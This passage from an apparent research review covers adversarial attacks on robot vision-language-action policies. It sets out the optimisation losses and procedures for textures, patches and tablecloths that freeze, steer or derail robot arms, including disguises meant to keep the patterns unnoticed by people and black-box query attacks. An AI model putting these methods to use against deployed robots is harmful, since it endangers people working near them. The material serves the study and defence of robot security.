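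Tex3D also restricts the pattern by choosing one colour for each vertex (corner point) of the mesh and blending the colours in between, rather than choosing every pixel of a texture map. An object has far fewer vertices than a texture map has pixels, so the pattern is smoother and less likely to depend on quirks of a single model.

### Tex3D's results in simulation

Chen and colleagues attacked the objects in each task, including bowls, milk cartons and tins of tomato sauce, and ran every task 50 times. The table shows failure rates under untargeted attacks, in per cent, averaged over LIBERO's four suites. "One frame" is a texture optimised on a single picture. The next two columns show results with only one of Tex3D's two main ideas, either the vertex colours or the optimisation over time.

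| Model | No attack | Random noise | One frame | Vertex colours only | Over time only | Tex3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1 | 31.1 | 69.0 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 6.5 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 76.0 |
| π0 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 52.6 | 57.7 | 63.0 | 71.8 |
| π0.5 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 45.4 | 51.2 | 58.3 | 69.3 |

Even a texture optimised on one frame causes most of the harm, which suggests that the policies are sensitive to an object's appearance throughout the task. Optimising over time and using vertex colours matter most on π0.5, where leaving out the first weakens the attack by 18.1 percentage points and leaving out the second weakens it by 11.0. On OpenVLA, the reductions are 12.6 and 5.2 points. All four models failed least often on the Object suite, perhaps because a policy that has memorised where things are in each scene depends less on what the target looks like.

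An unfamiliar colour might also confuse a policy, so Chen and colleagues repainted the objects green, red, yellow and blue. These colours raised OpenVLA's failure rate on Spatial from 15.6% to between 18.8% and 24.4%. Random noise on the surface raised it to 24.6%, and Tex3D raised it to 95.8%.

The result of the noise control depends on the kind of noise, however. When Dai and colleagues replaced a bowl's whole texture with random noise, OpenVLA's success on Spatial fell from 77% to 53%, while π0.5's fell only from 99% to 98%. An odd-looking bowl can thus account for a substantial part of OpenVLA's failures but very little of π0.5's. The tablecloth experiments had the most careful control, using random patterns with the same average and maximum colour change as the optimised pattern and similar smoothness. These random patterns lowered π0.5's success by an average of 6.3 percentage points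 relative to a plain cloth, while the optimised pattern lowered it by 43.8.

An independent test of Tex3D found almost no effect, but it covered only policies that were not used to optimise the texture. Liu, Li and colleagues used the released code to make a texture for a bowl against OpenVLA-OFT. They then ran π0 and π0.5 with the original bowl, a bowl put through the same conversion without a pattern, and the adversarial bowl. π0 succeeded in 148, 154 and 151 of 160 attempts respectively, and π0.5 in 159, 159 and 158. Chen and colleagues had reported failure rates of 28% to 44% on these two models with textures made for the original OpenVLA. The test does not contradict their white-box results, but it casts doubt on how easily a Tex3D texture transfers to a different kind of policy.

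### Is a texture more robust than a patch?

In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, a flat patch was the stronger attack when the camera and objects were in their usual positions. Patches made with the method of Wang and colleagues caused OpenVLA to fail in every attempt under those conditions, but the failure rate fell to 67.4% with a different camera angle and to 63.4% with the object rotated. With Tex3D's object textures, the rate stayed between about 80.8% and 88.1% across changes in camera angle, object rotation and object position.

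Part of this advantage comes from how the attacks were optimised. Tex3D used several viewpoints of a three-dimensional object, whereas Wang and colleagues only rotated and slanted a flat picture. A fairer comparison would use a patch optimised with correct perspective, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They treat the patch as a 25 cm square lying in the scene. For each camera, they compute where its four corners appear in the image, which determines how the flat patch should look from there. They also compare the patch's depth with the scene's at each pixel and let nearer objects cover it.

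They optimised the patch on FastWAM, a policy that also models how the scene will change, then laid it under the object the robot had to pick up. The table shows failure rates in per cent for two policies not used in the optimisation, averaged over LIBERO's four suites. "Elsewhere" is whichever of three fixed spots on the tabletop caused the most failures.

| Model | No patch | Random patch under the object | Optimised patch elsewhere | Optimised patch under the object |
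|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 7.0 | 23.8 | 50.0 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 | 50.8 |

A flat pattern can therefore disrupt π0 about as much as Tex3D, whose average was 71.8% with full access to the model. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, and Tex3D was clearly stronger on OpenVLA-OFT. But much of a texture's advantage seems to come from being close to the object, and a well-placed sheet of paper can be close too. The patch stays behind when the robot lifts the object, but it may already have disrupted the task by then.

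A tablecloth is flat, but it is so large that the arm can't hide much of it. On Spatial, the 60 by 40 cm cloth of Liu, Li and colleagues filled about 24% of the main view and 40% of the wrist view, compared with about 5% for a typical pasted patch. When they used the EDPA losses of Xu and colleagues to optimise a cloth instead of two pasted patches, π0's failure rate rose from 50.8% to 85.8%, and π0.5's from 31.8% to 43.0%. The cloth's size and position explain only part of the increase, because it also received more optimisation updates, and even a plain cloth made π0 fail in 24.3% of attempts.

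### What a texture costs the attacker

An attacker with a flat patch only has to put it down in the right place, but Tex3D needs the object's mesh to know where each colour will appear. In simulation, the attacker can read the mesh from the simulator's files, together with the object's position and the lighting. For a real mug, the attacker would have to find a 3D model or scan the mug, then fit a printed cover over it or replace it with a copy, as Chen and colleagues did with 3D-printed objects.

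Dai and colleagues point out that Tex3D also makes a separate texture for each task, while their own method, UniTexture, uses one texture for all ten tasks in a suite. Liu, Li and colleagues ran Tex3D for 5,000 updates. At 7.2 seconds per update, that would take about ten hours for one task and about 100 hours for all ten.

Changing the target is also harder with a texture, because a pattern computed for a bowl's mesh does not fit a milk carton. Liu, Lin and colleagues could redirect their flat patch without changing its pattern. In six tasks that each involved two objects, they slid it from under the first object to under the second. Across five policies, the robots failed in 290 of 300 attempts, and in 253 of those failures they had already handled the first object correctly.

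## Is the robot being steered or merely failing?

An "attack success rate" of 90% usually means only that the robot failed its task 90% of the time, not that it did what the attacker wanted. Despite its title, *When Robots Obey the Patch* mainly reports lower task success, and Tae and Lee state that DRIFT aims to raise the failure rate, whatever the robot does instead. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) optimise natural-looking patches to trigger a chosen action, but they also count an attack as successful whenever the task fails. OpenVLA fails 23.5% of the time with no patch in view, so by that definition a patch with no effect would have a 23.5% success rate.

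Some studies correct for these ordinary failures, but not all in the same way. With $S_0$ as the robot's success rate without the attack and $S_1$ as its success rate under attack, a paper might report any of these:

$$1-S_1,\qquad S_0-S_1,\qquad \frac{S_0-S_1}{S_0}$$

*VLA-RISK*, a benchmark that pastes misleading words into camera images, uses the last of the three formulas, the relative drop in success. Labels naming the wrong objects cut OpenVLA's success rate from 72.5% to 31.0%, which is a failure rate of 69.0%, a drop of 41.5 percentage points, or a relative drop of 57.2%. All three formulas measure only how often the robot failed, not what it did.

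### Five outcomes, ordered by control

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| The task fails | share of attempts in which the robot does not complete the instructed task |
| The robot freezes | share of images or steps for which the policy outputs no movement |
| The pattern pushes the arm in one direction | average change in one action value, compared with the policy's own prediction for the unaltered image |
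| The pattern disrupts a chosen object | share of failed attempts in which the robot still handled the other object correctly |
| The robot carries out a different task | share of attempts in which the robot completes the attacker's task |

Outcomes further down the table are harder to produce by accident. A disrupted robot can fail in many ways, but it will hardly ever pick up the attacker's object by chance, as the TRAP experiments with noise patches showed. The order is a poor guide to danger, since a flailing arm is probably worse than one that stands still.

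The measure for a chosen object can give a good score to a patch that simply takes effect late. Liu, Lin and colleagues used it for a patch lying under the second of two objects, and the robot handles the other object first.

### Freezing

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to make a policy stop moving, regardless of what its user asks. Their perturbation covers the whole camera image rather than a patch of it, and changes each colour value by at most 4/255, or about 1.6% of the range. An attacker could not print it and lay it on a table, so they would have to alter the image between the camera and the policy, unlike in the other attacks discussed here.

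The attack raises the probability of a token that stops the robot. For OpenVLA this is a "do nothing" token, and for SpatialVLA and π0 it is the token that ends an action sequence. (The original π0 has no action tokens, so the team presumably attacked a version that does.) For each image $x$, the attacker starts with 20 instructions $\ell_i$ and alternates between two searches:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{\ell_i^{*}\in\mathrm{Syn}(\ell_i)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{20}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x',\ell_i^{*}),\,\text{freeze}\big)$$

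The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the policy outputs the freezing token. The inner search swaps words for synonyms to find wordings that resist freezing, and the outer search adjusts the image to freeze the policy under all those wordings at once. Some of the wordings drift into nonsense, as when "scale" becomes "weighing machine" and eventually "see cable car". The team then tested each image with the task's original instruction and counted the images on which the policy froze (in per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites):

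| Change to the image | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| optimised for one instruction | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| optimised for 20 varied instructions | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| the same, with the synonym search | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

Noise of the same strength almost never freezes a policy, so these rates are good evidence of control. Most of the effect comes from optimising for many instructions, and the synonym search adds only 2 to 11 percentage points. The strength of the perturbation matters more. On SpatialVLA, a limit of 1/255 had almost no effect, while 8/255 froze the policy on over 95% of images.

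These figures count images, not attempts at a task. Han and colleagues include FreezeVLA in a table of task failures, but the rates they give for OpenVLA match the original paper's freezing rates on each suite. The column seems to mix frozen images with failed attempts because both papers call their measure "attack success rate".

To measure control during whole attempts, Han and colleagues use attack precision (AP). If attempt $i$ lasts $T^{(i)}$ steps, and the robot's action matches the attacker's target in $T^{(i)}_{\text{target}}$ of them, then over $N$ attempts

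$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T^{(i)}_{\text{target}}}{T^{(i)}}$$

When the attacker's target is for the arm to stand still, the score is the share of steps in which it does so. An attempt of 400 steps in which the arm stops for good after step 100 scores 75%. OpenVLA averaged 82.0% under patches made with white-box access and 67.3% under patches made with black-box access. The failure rates were 100% and 86.0%, so they overstate how much the attacker controlled the robot in both cases.

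OpenVLA also scored 25.0% with no patch, so a quarter of its normal steps already match the target. Because this baseline has no patch, comparing it with the patched score can't show whether the optimisation or the mere presence of a patch causes the freezing, though Han and colleagues take the difference as confirmation that the optimisation does. To support that conclusion, they would need the attack precision of the unoptimised patch they ran when they measured task failure.

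### UniTexture: one texture, ten tasks, one direction

UniTexture, the attack by Dai and colleagues, is a good test case because they measured task success and steering in the same attempts. The attacker picks a target action and uses a single recolouring of a bowl or plate for all ten tasks in a suite. In the main experiments, the target action is a full-size upward movement (+1 on the vertical axis).

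Dai and colleagues first tune the renderer's lighting and materials until the object in its normal colours matches the simulator's picture. They then draw eight recorded frames at a time from across the ten tasks and update the texture 50 times before drawing the next eight. For OpenVLA, the loss is the cross-entropy against the bin for the target value, as in TMA. For π0.5, which has no bins, they take a demonstrated action chunk and set the vertical value of all its $H$ movements to +1. With $A^{*}$ as the altered chunk, $\epsilon$ as random noise and $v$ as the direction the policy predicts, the loss is

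$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[v_{h,z}-(A^{*}-\epsilon)_{h,z}\right]^2$$

where $z$ marks the vertical dimension. This is the loss used to train flow-matching policies, but with a falsified demonstration and only one dimension counted.

To measure steering, the policy predicts twice from the same simulator state, once from the image with the texture and once from the unaltered image. The robot executes only the first prediction. The target direction shift (TDS) over $T$ steps is

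$$\text{TDS} = \frac{100}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sigma\left(a_i^{\text{adv}}-a_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is +1 for an upward target and −1 for a downward one. TDS is not a percentage of steps or a distance. Its unit is a hundredth of an action unit, so a TDS of 10 means that the texture raised the vertical command by 0.1 on average. At 5 centimetres per unit, that is about 5 millimetres per step.

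The table gives success rates in per cent, from 100 attempts per entry, and the shifts in TDS units. The noise texture is random and unoptimised.

| Model | Suite, object | Success, normal | Success, noise | Success, UniTexture | Shift, noise | Shift, UniTexture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial, plate | 84 | 80 | 53 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| OpenVLA | Spatial, bowl | 84 | 53 | 25 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
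| OpenVLA | Goal, plate | 80 | 67 | 58 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| OpenVLA | Goal, bowl | 80 | 62 | 29 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| π0.5 | Spatial, plate | 99 | 97 | 33 | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| π0.5 | Spatial, bowl | 99 | 98 | 40 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| π0.5 | Goal, plate | 97 | 97 | 77 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| π0.5 | Goal, bowl | 97 | 95 | 72 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

Mean success falls from 90.0% to 48.4%, but the texture affects the two models differently. With the bowl in the Spatial suite, OpenVLA's success drops to 25%, the lowest figure in the table. The texture was meant to send the arm upward, but the average command shifted slightly downward, by about a millimetre per step, so the robot was failing without being steered. The texture does steer π0.5, whose shifts are clearly positive and several times as large as those under noise, but the model still completes about three quarters of its tasks in the Goal suite.

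Dai and colleagues also count the share of steps in which the command shifts upward by at least 0.01. This threshold is easy to meet. A shift of two OpenVLA bins is enough, and noise textures reached 44.0% in one setting. In OpenVLA's failed runs with the bowl, the share was 33.3%, hardly more than the 30.3% under noise. For π0.5 with the same bowl, it was 65.5%, compared with 42.6% under noise.

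Dai and colleagues suggest that steering failed on OpenVLA partly because the model is fragile when objects look unusual, and partly because a changed token can disturb the ones that follow. The first explanation fits better. A bowl texture made for the Goal suite left OpenVLA with 24% success on Spatial, and one made for π0.5 left it with 26%, almost the same as the 25% under the texture made for OpenVLA on Spatial. By contrast, OpenVLA's textures left π0.5 at 92% to 97%. Tokens can't be the whole explanation, because TMA patches use the same kind of loss and brought OpenVLA's predictions close to a chosen value.

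The texture's effect depends heavily on its target direction. For π0.5 with the plate in the Spatial suite, the success rate was 33% with an upward target and 91% with a downward one, which produced a shift of only 2.7. Horizontal targets produced shifts of 3.8 to 5.6 and success rates of 38% to 68%. Dai and colleagues point out that the arm has to move down to reach an object anyway, so a downward push often matches the motion the task requires. In one failed attempt with an upward target, the arm kept alternating between the texture's upward push and the policy's own downward corrections.

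### Harmless patches cause failures too

When Liu, Lin and colleagues put a patch of random colours under the object to be grasped, FastWAM's success rate fell from 95.5% to 62.25%. An unoptimised, normal-looking patch, which Han and colleagues used as a control, raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%.

Two more studies ran such controls. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed patches at random positions in the image, and *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested EDPA patches. The table gives failure rates in per cent. The last column gives the increase in failures from the harmless patch as a share of the increase from the optimised patch.

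| Study | Model | No patch | Harmless patch | Optimised patch | Share, harmless patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | FastWAM | 4.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 | 53 |
| | LaWAM | 1.0 | 7.8 | 63.3 | 11 |
| | Cosmos Policy | 1.5 | 14.0 | 61.3 | 21 |
| Han and colleagues (black-box) | OpenVLA | 23.5 | 39.5 | 86.0 | 26 |
| | π0-FAST | 14.5 | 20.8 | 100 | 7 |
| Pang and colleagues | OpenVLA | 31.3 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 56 |
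| | UniVLA | 6.9 | 32.5 | 54.1 | 54 |
| Wu and colleagues (Long only) | OpenVLA | 45.8 | 75.8 | 99.2 | 56 |
| | OpenVLA-OFT | 9.0 | 20.0 | 91.0 | 13 |

The share ranges from 7% to 56%, so each study has to measure its own rather than apply a standard correction. Pang and colleagues' high shares partly reflect a weaker attack, because they made their patches without access to the robot policies. The harmless patches also raised the failure rate far more for some models than for others. π0.5, for example, failed in 3.4% of attempts without a patch and 5.4% with random noise.

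Pang and colleagues also tried a plain grey square. OpenVLA failed in 51.9% of attempts with it, about as often as with noise. The content of an unoptimised patch therefore hardly matters for this model, and the harm probably comes from covering part of the scene or from the mere presence of an odd square. UniVLA failed somewhat less often with grey (25.7% of attempts) than with noise (32.5%).

Without these controls, a weak attack can look effective. Han and colleagues report an attack success rate of 42.3% for a query-based version of TMA on OpenVLA. Their harmless patch reaches 39.5%, and it causes more failures than the attack on the Object and Long suites.

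### Ordinary changes to the scene

Many policies also fail when nobody has added a pattern. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues tested ten policies, changing one aspect of the simulated scene at a time. The table shows success rates in per cent for three of the policies.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
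| arm's starting position | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Changed lighting alone makes OpenVLA fail in 95.6% of attempts, about as often as many of the attacks do. A high failure rate on this model is therefore weak evidence that an attack does more than an ordinary change in the scene would. The same rate on OpenVLA-OFT is stronger evidence, since different lighting or a different background reduces that model's success rate comparatively little. Fei and colleagues attribute much of its resistance to lighting changes to the wrist camera. When they replaced the third-person view with a black image, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. If a patch visible only in that view caused more failures than a black image, it would have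 to be misleading the policy and not just hiding information from it.

Newer policies have closed some of these gaps. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeds in 98.3% of attempts under changed lighting and 93.3% with changed backgrounds, but only 69.7% with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all the changes, 2.1 percentage points above π0.5, but only 60.9% for camera changes and 58.4% for layout changes.

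*VLA-RISK* uses words chosen to mislead but does not optimise their pixels, so they lie somewhere between an ordinary change and an attack. Besides the wrong object names, contradictory verbs cut OpenVLA's success from 57.5% to 21.5%, and false directions cut it from 82.0% to 39.0%. The main comparison is with unaltered images, so some of the loss may come from having any text pasted into the scene. Testing a nonsense word in the same place would show how much. When the robot succeeded despite the words, it still took about 21 more steps on average, a slowdown that a failure rate does not measure.

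### Matching the control to the claim

To show that a pattern causes failures, a study needs attempts without it from the same starting positions, and attempts with a harmless pattern of the same size in the same place. The robot must also be able to do the task without the pattern. *PASA-KV* (2026) rightly leaves a drawer task out of its attack comparison because the robot failed all ten attempts without a patch. For textures, another control is to use the attacker's renderer to draw the object in its normal colours. Dai and colleagues ran this control too, and success rates stayed between 77% and 100%.

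To show steering, the study should also apply its steering measure to the harmless pattern and test opposite targets. If textures optimised for "up" and for "down" both made the arm rise, rising would just be how that policy fails.

Wu and colleagues added controls for the size and direction of the errors. Once an EDPA patch had a clear effect on OpenVLA-OFT, they left it in place for five action chunks, or two seconds. Then they removed it and let the policy continue from where the arm had ended up. For comparison, they ran the policy on clean images and added errors of the same average size to its actions, either in a new random direction for each chunk or in one random direction throughout. On the Long suite, the robot then completed its task in 36.2% of attempts after the EDPA patch, 89.9% after errors in changing directions, 87.0% after errors in a constant direction and 95.7% after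 a random patch.

The patch's errors are thus more harmful than their size or steadiness can explain, although nobody aimed them in a particular direction. Wu and colleagues could not identify the cause. Direction may be part of it, because they picked their constant direction at random, and in UniTexture's results an upward push does much more damage than a downward one. No object left the workspace in any attempt, and every failed attempt ended because the robot ran out of steps.

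## Why can the pattern look harmless to people?

Anyone who notices a strange print beside a robot arm can pick it up and throw it away, so an attacker wants a pattern that nobody thinks to remove. Researchers call such patterns stealthy, natural or imperceptible, and these words can mean three different things:

- People cannot see the change. A bowl with the pattern looks the same as a bowl without it.
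- People see the pattern but take it for decoration or clutter, as with a mottled tablecloth or a sticker.
- The pattern shows ordinary, recognisable content, such as a photograph of a car.

A pattern can look harmless because people can't see it, because it passes for decoration, or because it shows something recognisable. An attack can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, a picture of a car is recognisable but easy to see, while a mottled tablecloth can pass for decoration without showing anything recognisable. Each standard needs its own test. To test invisibility, a researcher can show people altered and unaltered pictures and ask which is which. To test whether a pattern passes for decoration, the researcher has to ask people who don't know about the attack whether anything in the room looks out of place. With a recognisable picture, it also matters whether people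 would expect to find it on a workbench.

Many patches probably meet none of these standards. Han and colleagues describe the patches that UADA, UPA and TMA produce as noise-like or visually irregular, and Chen and colleagues consider flat patches easy to detect because they look unnatural. Both groups are promoting an alternative, but the description is plausible because the losses used in these three attacks reward only errors in the robot's actions.

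### Why people and models react differently

During training, a neural network learns to use any image feature that helps it predict the right output, including features that people hardly use. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) distinguish the predominant signal in an altered photograph, which shows the original object, from the subordinate signal, which the attacker added. People base their answers on the predominant signal and dismiss the subordinate one as noise if they notice it at all, but the network bases its answer on the subordinate one. One possible reason is that networks rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape.

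Alterations that fool networks can also influence people, but less strongly. In one experiment, 38 people briefly saw photographs altered to make networks mistake, say, a dog for a cat. They chose the wrong animal about 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the same alteration was upside down. In three further experiments, with almost 400 participants each and no time limit, people compared two versions of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Their choices leaned slightly the way the networks' did, by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale where 0 means random choice. The largest alterations changed each colour value by only 16 levels out of 255, and the smallest by 2.

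People can see all of a pattern that passes for decoration, but they can't tell by looking how the robot's policy will respond to it. The danger comes from that response. A knife looks dangerous because people know what knives do, but few people have had a reason to learn what the pattern on a tablecloth can do to a robot.

However, people can sometimes guess how a machine will label a pattern. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told online participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to choose between its label and a random one. 87% of participants did better than chance on photographs with a small optimised patch in one corner, and 83% did on textured 3D objects made by the method of Athalye and colleagues.

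Those percentages count everyone who beat chance, however slightly. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the machine on 73% of the patched photographs and 60% of the textured objects, where guessing would give 50%. They also ran their own test with abstract images and four possible labels, where guessing would give 25%. Agreement was 49.8% when the wrong labels were random, but 28.5% when the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image, such as an orange curve. People seem to rely on superficial resemblances, which help more with some images than with others.

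A pattern that changes what a robot does may look harmless because, as Han and colleagues point out, a robot action has no visual form of its own for the pattern to resemble. By contrast, Zhou and Firestone note that the sticker that made an image classifier label a banana a "toaster" looks quite like a toaster, and they conjecture that visible, robust attacks will tend to look like their target. Some patches against robots develop arm-like shapes, but otherwise a person has little to suggest that a print would make a robot stop moving.

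### Limits on colour change

The simplest way to make a pattern look harmless is to limit how far each colour value may move from the original, as FreezeVLA does. Chen and colleagues tested Tex3D with limits of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. They also tested a "naturalness" setting, which combines the 64/255 limit with a penalty on the average squared difference from the normal texture. They call the changes "nearly imperceptible" under this setting and under the 16/255 limit, and OpenVLA still failed in over 90% of attempts on the Spatial suite.

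The description may not fit the naturalness setting. A limit of 64/255 lets each colour value move by a quarter of its range, which can turn a medium grey of (128, 128, 128) into a raspberry pink of (192, 64, 128). The penalty makes such changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Changing one sixteenth of the surface by the full 64 levels incurs the same penalty as changing all of it by 16, because $64^2/16 = 16^2$. Veerabadran and colleagues considered 32 levels larger than usual for adversarial images and worried that changes of that size might hide parts of the photograph.

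Smaller changes are harder to see, but they tend not to survive printing, and Zhou and Firestone note that they also transfer worst to other systems. So an attacker who prints the pattern usually has to make a visible change and disguise it as something innocent.

The adversarial tablecloth in *RefCloth* is of this kind. Liu, Li and colleagues start from a plain, warm light grey and allow changes of up to 64/255. They choose colours at only 33 by 33 points and blend between them, so on a cloth of 60 by 40 cm the pattern has no detail finer than about one or two centimetres. With $\Delta$ as the change from the plain cloth, they maximise

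$$\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}[\text{change in the policy's features}] - \lambda_a\,\overline{\Delta^2} - \lambda_{tv}\,\text{TV}(\Delta)$$

The second term penalises strong colours. The third, total variation (TV), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. In a row of eleven pixels, the differences add up to 10 if the values alternate between 0 and 1, but only to 1 if they rise smoothly from 0 to 1. The pattern should therefore have soft blotches instead of static and be more plausible as a fabric print, although neither penalty measures whether people would accept it as one.

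### A picture to imitate

Huang and colleagues go a step further with TRAP, the attack that replaces a policy's reasoning, by making the patch resemble a chosen picture, such as a photograph of a sports car. Without such a constraint, they observe, the optimisation tends to produce meaningless patterns that people notice easily. Their content loss passes the patch $\delta$ and the reference picture $I_{\text{ref}}$ through a pretrained image network and compares the values in one of its layers:

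$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{N}\left\|\phi(\delta)-\phi(I_{\text{ref}})\right\|_2^2$$

where $\phi$ is the output of that layer and $N$ is the number of values in it. Comparing these values rather than the pixels keeps the outline and layout of the car but leaves the exact colours free to serve the attack. For printed patches, Huang and colleagues add this loss to the attack's own losses with a weight of 1.5, and a total-variation loss with a weight of 100.

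Huang and colleagues also tried generating the patch with a small image network rather than adjusting its pixels directly. They fed the network fixed random noise and adjusted its parameters until its output worked as a patch. Such networks produce smooth, coherent shapes more readily than fine noise. The optimisation gave natural appearance a high weight at first and a lower one later, so the picture formed before the attack took priority. They judged the result to be much closer to the reference picture, and on a real robot it was almost as effective as a directly optimised patch.

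The patches in the simulated tests were not disguised to look harmless, because those tests were meant to measure only whether the attack worked. The hijack rates of 34% to 76% in simulation therefore come from patches with no restrictions on their appearance.

### Searching inside an image generator

An attacker can also consider only images that an image generator produces. A diffusion model, the most common type, starts from random noise and removes it step by step to form a picture, so the starting noise largely determines the result. In *DMT-Attack*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave such a model unchanged and search for starting noise that produces a disruptive tablecloth texture. A separate network proposes starting noise to suit a text prompt. A filter rejects textures that are too speckled, too saturated or too uniform. The researchers test the rest in simulation and use the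 results to guide the next proposals. The search uses the robot policy's attention maps but not its gradients.

Xia and colleagues tested the textures on π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, counting only attempts that had succeeded with a plain colour in the same place. The robot failed in 57.9% of these attempts with the searched textures, 44.7% with the patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* and 19.7% with random natural textures. The average failure rate with random textures was 7.5% for π0.5 but 31.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, so almost any busy surface makes OpenVLA-OFT somewhat less reliable.

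Each combination of model and suite had only 18 to 29 usable attempts. Every texture also occupied the same upper-left region of the image, so the tests give little evidence of how well a real cloth spread under the objects would blend in.

### How DURA disguises a patch

DURA, the attack by Han and colleagues, doesn't wait for finished pictures but steers the diffusion model while it is removing noise:

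1. Take an ordinary picture as the seed. An encoder compresses it into a latent, a smaller array of numbers on which the diffusion model works.
2. Add noise to the latent, but only about half of the full amount, so that some of the picture's structure survives.
3. Remove the noise without any attack, and save the latent after every step. These saved latents are the anchors.
4. Go back to the noisy latent and remove the noise again, this time pushing the latent towards the attacker's target action after each step.
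5. Decode the final latent into a patch.

With $z_t$ as the latent under attack, $z_t^{\text{anc}}$ as the anchor for the same step and $D$ as one step of noise removal, the update in step 4 is

$$u = D\big(0.8\,z_t + 0.2\,z_t^{\text{anc}}\big), \qquad z_{t-1} = u - s\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the direction in which the attacker's loss rises and $s$ is the size of the push. The mixing pulls the latent a fifth of the way back towards the ordinary picture every time. If noise removal left the remaining difference unchanged, only about 11% of a single push would survive ten further steps. The attack has to keep renewing its effect, while the diffusion model keeps turning the result into something that looks like a picture.

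The loss measures how far the policy's action is from the target action, such as standing still. It weights position by 1, rotation by 0.5 and the gripper by 0.2. To make the patch universal, the loss is averaged over frames from many runs. With white-box access, Han and colleagues compute $g_t$, the gradient of this loss with respect to the current latent, by backpropagating through the policy and the decoder.

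When the gradients are hidden, they estimate the direction by trial and error. They create $K$ noisy variants of the current latent, turn each into a patch, paste it into the frames and ask the policy for its actions. If variant $k$ contains the random noise $\epsilon_k$ and produces the loss $L_k$, the estimate is

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k-b)\,\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_k$$

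Here $b$ is a reference value such as the average loss, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much noise the variants contain. Take a single number in the latent, two variants and $\alpha_t = 0.5$, which makes the fraction equal to 1. If adding 1 to the number gives a loss of 0.2 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, then with $b = 0.4$ the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-0.2)(1) + (0.2)(-1)\big] = -0.2$$

Subtracting a negative direction raises the number, and raising it lowered the loss. Han and colleagues use 2,048 variants in each of 100 updates, so one patch takes 204,800 queries.

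When the attacker had white-box access to the model, the robot failed every attempt on all four LIBERO suites, whether it ran OpenVLA or π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. The table gives failure rates in per cent for patches made using only queries to the model. The ordinary patch is the unoptimised control. The patches labelled "BridgeData" were made using a version of OpenVLA trained on real recordings, then pasted into the simulator.

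| Model | Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | none | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| | ordinary | 27.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 39.5 |
| | DURA | 100 | 96.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| | DURA, BridgeData | 97.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| π0-FAST | none | 12.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 14.5 |
| | ordinary | 21.8 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 41.4 | 20.8 |
| | DURA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

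The effect is large in nearly every case, so a patch can evidently look natural and still work. On π0-FAST, TMA raised the failure rate to only 58.0%, even with white-box access. The results for OpenVLA on Long are less convincing, because the ordinary patch already causes 67% of attempts to fail and the BridgeData patch adds only 7 percentage points. If each figure comes from 100 attempts, as Han and colleagues' precision scores do, chance could explain that difference. The figures for OpenVLA without a patch are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, so they may not come from new runs.

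Fewer queries made the attack weaker. In a separate test, the failure rate fell from 100% with 2,048 queries per update to 49% with 128. The test was presumably on Spatial, the only suite in the table where OpenVLA's failure rate reaches 100%.

Making the patch small is another way to keep people from noticing it. With white-box access on Spatial, DURA had a modest effect when the patch covered up to 1% of the image, but the robot failed in 77% of attempts at 2% and 99% at 5%. *VLAGuard* (2026) lists visibility to human operators among the limits on patch size. It reports a similar threshold for a different attack, with failure rates of 70% to 80% when the patch covered 2% of the view.

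### Computed scores are not human judgements

To support the claim that DURA's patches look natural, Han and colleagues pasted eight patches from each attack into ten scenes and computed six measures on the area around the patch.

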